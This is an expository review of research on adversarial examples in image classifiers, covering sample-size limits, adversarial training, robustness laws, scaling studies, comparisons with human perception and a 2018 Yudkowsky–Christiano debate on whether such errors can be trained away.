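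Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 5, and the learner has one training example. On a new example, the pattern contributes about 10,000 towards the correct answer and the noise typically shifts the score by 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. An attacker who may change each entry by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and more than half of new examples change class. If the learner averages 25 examples, the average absolute value falls to about 1.2. The same attack lowers the score by only 2,900, and the classifier still gets nearly every example right.

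A number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to withstand changes of size ε to each of d entries. No learning method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples the error under attack is close to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore takes roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, although the constants in the model may not apply to photographs.

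The limit exists because a few noisy examples give only a weak estimate of θ. If the estimate's entries are all smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an example of one class, or add it to an example of the other. The training data then provide no way to tell the two classes apart. This perturbation depends on the data and not on the learner, so it works against every classifier trained on those data.

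A shortage of data can therefore produce attacks that transfer, even though the noise in this model covers every direction. But in the numerical example, an attack on a classifier trained on one data point lowers the score of a classifier trained on a different data point by only about 400. The model does not explain why attacks also transfer between networks trained on separate images.

Suitable prior knowledge can replace the extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also study a model in which every entry is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand attack. A classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of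 training digits a network needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Robustness also seems to require more examples than ordinary accuracy does on real images. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of a collection of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Sixty-six million exact labels

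No collection of photographs is both very large and free of labelling errors, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated an artificial dataset called SineNet. Each picture is 60 by 60 pixels and shows a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program drew every curve from 1,200 random numbers and calculated the label from the curve's coordinates, so memorised wrong labels cannot explain the results.

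Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these pictures, more than 50 times as many as ImageNet has, and used each one only once. Its accuracy on new pictures was 98.75 percent, compared with 97.95 percent for a network trained on about two million pictures and 89.35 percent for one trained on about 33,000.

They attacked the network in two ways. One attack made a change to the pixels with a total length of at most 0.15, which is very hard to see. The other changed the 1,200 numbers that define the curve, so the result was always another possible SineNet picture, and a program recalculated its label. They also trained a network on pictures with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, which is 32 times the pixel attack's limit.

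| Training | Attack | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75 |
| Ordinary | On the pixels | 12.86 |
| Ordinary | On the numbers behind the curve, at the most effective size | 94.8 |
| With pixel noise | On the pixels | 92.84 |

Training with noise reduced the share of pictures misclassified under attack from 87 to 7 percent. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that would start or stop crossing themselves after a very small change, which are hard for people too.

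This is good evidence that missing constraints matter. Sixty-six million correct labels did not determine how the network classifies pictures just outside the natural set, but adding the assumption that noise leaves the label unchanged mostly did. The experiment is less informative about why ordinary training produced wrong answers on those pictures. Noise also obscures faint patterns, so adding it would also help a network that had relied on the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Kindermans and Staats accept that their results do not rule out this explanation.

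Training on noise also becomes less effective as images get larger. At 120 by 120 pixels, an attack of length 0.30 changes each pixel about as much as an attack of length 0.15 did on the smaller images, and it reduced the accuracy of a noise-trained network to 88.52 percent. The region around the natural images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so filling it with random noise takes ever more data. Noise training was also much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Kindermans and Staats expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still be vulnerable.

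### Models trained on images and captions

The largest collections of photographs pair images with captions from the web. CLIP, a model by OpenAI, learns from such pairs to give an image and its caption similar internal representations. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that earlier work found CLIP vulnerable to adversarial examples. They ran a more extreme test, starting from random static and adjusting the pixels to raise the image's similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom".

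CLIP typically gives a natural image and a simple caption that fits it a similarity of about 0.3. Salvatore and colleagues searched for changes to static that would raise its similarity to a caption, and reached 0.6 with an image that still looked like static. The search worked just as well for a caption of random letters. CLIP evidently did not learn to reject images that resemble no photograph, despite training on a huge variety of photographs and captions.

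More data does not always help much with ordinary damage to images either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists average error rates on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged images. CLIP models of the same size had an error rate of 38.4 percent after training on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection, and 37.5 percent after training on two billion. A model trained on OpenAI's own collection had an error rate of 35.6 percent, so the choice of images seems to matter at least as much as their number.

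### Adversarial training and its overfitting

Adversarial training adds constraints around each training image directly, by minimising the loss on the worst permitted version of each:

minimise over w: Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ) ]

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it. Starting from a small random perturbation, it moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, then cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε. It repeats this step about ten times before each weight update.

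Adversarial training requires a classifier to give the same label to every image within a set bound of a training image. With a bound of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so one label covers as many as 10^3,780 images. As with data augmentation, the engineer supplies the assumption that these images belong to the same class.

A network can meet this requirement around its training images without meeting it elsewhere. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide ResNet in this way on CIFAR-10. It classified every training image correctly, even under attack. On test images, it classified about 87 percent correctly when they were unperturbed but only 47 percent when they were attacked. The attack therefore widened the generalisation gap from about 13 points to 53.

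During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Leslie Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting in 2020, and found that stopping at the peak avoided much of the loss. Prolonging ordinary training seldom does such harm, but an adversarially trained network seems to memorise a separate region around each training image, and a new photograph usually lies outside all of these regions.

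### Unlabelled and generated images

More images help against robust overfitting, even without human labels. In the example with 10,000 entries, a classifier trained on one labelled example is vulnerable to attack but almost always right about unperturbed examples. It can therefore label 25 more examples itself, and their average gives a robust classifier. Yair Carmon and colleagues (2019) proved that unlabelled data can close the gap in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. They also improved robustness on CIFAR-10 by having an ordinary classifier label extra images and then training adversarially on the result.

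Later work replaced the extra photographs with artificial ones. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, and reached a robust accuracy of 70.69 percent on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained one network entirely on generated images and reached a robust accuracy of 71.7 percent.

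These generators had learned mainly from CIFAR-10's own training images, so they could add little information beyond what those images and the generators' inductive bias contained. The original 50,000 images must therefore have held more useful constraints than adversarial training on them alone could extract, which means a shortage of labels is only part of the problem.

### A minimum size for smooth networks

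A network may also be too small to satisfy the constraints. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a minimum size for networks that fit noisy labels smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. If a network with p weights fits n examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

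L ≥ √(nd/p).

A network needs about nd weights to keep its Lipschitz constant L from growing with the size of the problem, where n is the number of training images and d is the number of input values per image. Fitting the training data without limiting L takes only about n weights. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. The small Inception that fitted random labels had 1.65 million weights, so the formula, which puts L at roughly √(nd/p) or more for a network with p weights, gives an L of at least about 10.

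The proof starts with a single smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. It can therefore be close to +1 or −1 on many inputs, but not both, and the rarer value occurs with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The function then fits n random labels with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L².

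The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the weights are not astronomically large. It also assumes isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions stay close to their average, either for all the data or within each of several groups. Later work relaxes some of these conditions:

- Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cover any bounded data, but their lower limit on L is only √(n/p). It says nothing useful about a network with many more weights than images.
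- *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (November 2026) obtains the original limit for a wider family of distributions, with an extra condition on the networks.
- *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes extensions to losses that classifiers commonly use.
- Garg, Jha and colleagues, in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, construct tasks on which a learner with limited computing time needs even more weights to be robust.

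Having enough weights does not guarantee robustness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that n(d + 1) numbers are enough to store every training image with its value, and so to define a function with a smooth bump of the right value around each image. This function fits the training set smoothly but is useless for any new image outside the bumps. Their law also applies only to networks that fit the noise, so it may not apply if training is stopped early.

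Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with at most about a billion in the robust networks of the time. They call such estimates highly speculative. Theirs uses all 14 million ImageNet images and assumes that the effective dimension of a photograph is about a hundredth of its 200,000 or so pixel values. For the 1.28 million competition images, the same reasoning gives about two billion weights. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which would reduce the requirement to about 50 million weights, fewer than AlexNet had. Because these figures differ so widely, the law is of little use for predicting how large a robust ImageNet network must be.

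### Returns to scale

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much size and data help in practice. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss under adversarial training with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other constants came from the experiments, and B and E also depended on how realistic the generated images were.

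The formula suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59 percent robust accuracy, compared with 70.69 percent for Wang and colleagues' network, which had 267 million weights and used the same amount of computation. Scaling up both the network and the data raised robust accuracy to 73.71 percent.

Further gains would take an enormous amount of computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 percent. Even with unlimited realistic images, reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The best network had taken a little over 10^21, so the prediction extends the measurements by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes that nobody finds a better training method or architecture.

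Bunzel reports the following accuracies for the best networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as of July 2026. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and stronger networks may exist elsewhere.

| Data set | Largest permitted change | Clean accuracy (percent) | Robust accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.5, with values from 0 to 1 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
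| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80 | 62.12 |

Robust accuracy is about 30 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many training images per class. This would be expected if robustness needs many examples of each class, but 100 classes are also inherently harder to tell apart than 10.

### When an attack also fools people

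Some of the remaining errors come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which attacks succeeded against their best network, and three members of the team tried to classify the perturbed versions. They got about 64 percent right on average, roughly 25 percentage points less than on the unperturbed versions. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 percent, close to the level where the formula predicts networks will stop improving. Both figures are rough, so the match may be partly coincidence.

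The team judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39 percent of these, the network and most of the viewers (here including the language model GPT-4) chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46 percent. Invalid images therefore account for a little over a quarter of the network's failures, and the network still trails people by 17 points.

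Guy Gaziv and colleagues also found that robust networks share some weaknesses with people. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, they adversarially trained networks on larger photographs and then attacked them with perturbations of length up to 30, whereas two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. When people saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, the attacks also changed what they reported seeing, but random perturbations of the same length had no effect. Fooling these networks requires changes that matter to people, which is what adversarial training is meant to achieve.

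### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Further from the training images, even robust networks differ greatly from people. Salvatore and colleagues studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0 to over 70 percent. For each class, they started from many images of random static and adjusted the pixels until the network was more than 90 percent confident of that class. They then measured how widely the resulting images were spread, using the participation ratio

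(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio was about 10 for natural images of one class and about 3,060, close to the maximum of 3,072, for an ordinary network with 94.78 percent clean accuracy. It fell as robust accuracy rose, but was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Most of the images still looked like static. Only a few classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, such as a deer, a dog and a horse, and these classes had among the lowest ratios. On ImageNet, the ratio was about 20 for natural images and above 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

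Salvatore and colleagues propose that this spread causes adversarial examples. If the images that a network classifies as cats fill nearly all of image space, any picture of a dog must be close to one of them. They support this with a geometric model in which a random point gets closer to a set as the set extends in more directions. In the real networks, too, images of static needed larger changes to be classified as a given class when that class had a lower ratio.

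The distance and ratio measurements are less independent than they look. The search starts from static, which varies equally in every direction. If a network reaches the 90 percent confidence threshold after only a tiny change to the static, the resulting images still vary in nearly every direction, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high ratio. Robust networks are also typically only 60 to 70 percent confident even about test images they classify correctly, so the threshold is harder for them to reach, which probably makes their sets look smaller.

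The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 covers only photographs that people took. People would also accept drawings and slightly noisy photographs as cats, so a search like the one for the networks would give a higher figure for people. However, even the most robust networks often confidently classify static as a cat, which people would not do.

These results are consistent with the vulnerability arising from missing constraints, since CIFAR-10 has no "none of these" label and no images of static. They also show that a constraint can change how a network classifies images far from those it covers. Adversarial training constrains a network only within 8/255 of its training images, yet it greatly reduced the range of static-like images that networks accepted.

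### Two predictions from 2018

In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether training could remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected that functions learned by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles", meaning special inputs on which they depart from what their designers intended. He did not expect a competitive method without squiggles to exist by the time people were trying to build human-level AI through machine learning. He also thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them on its own.

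Christiano guessed that a network must be larger, and so needs more data, to classify all perturbations of natural images correctly rather than just most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

Christiano was largely right about the resources that robustness requires. The sample-size results of Schmidt and colleagues, the law of Bubeck and Sellke and the measurements of Bartoldson and colleagues all support his view. It is still unknown whether large enough networks and enough data would remove the vulnerability completely. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that networks would eventually match people on CIFAR-10, but the computation required with current methods, though finite, is far out of reach.

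Yudkowsky's prediction about timing has held so far for image classifiers. Companies are now openly trying to build human-level AI, and the best leaderboard network still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10's test images under attack. His claim about computing power is harder to judge, because 10^30 operations is impractical for a classifier of tiny pictures but not physically impossible. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that better methods may eventually remove the squiggles. But those results concern small changes to photographs. Robust networks still accept static, which suggests that removing errors near natural images would not remove them everywhere.
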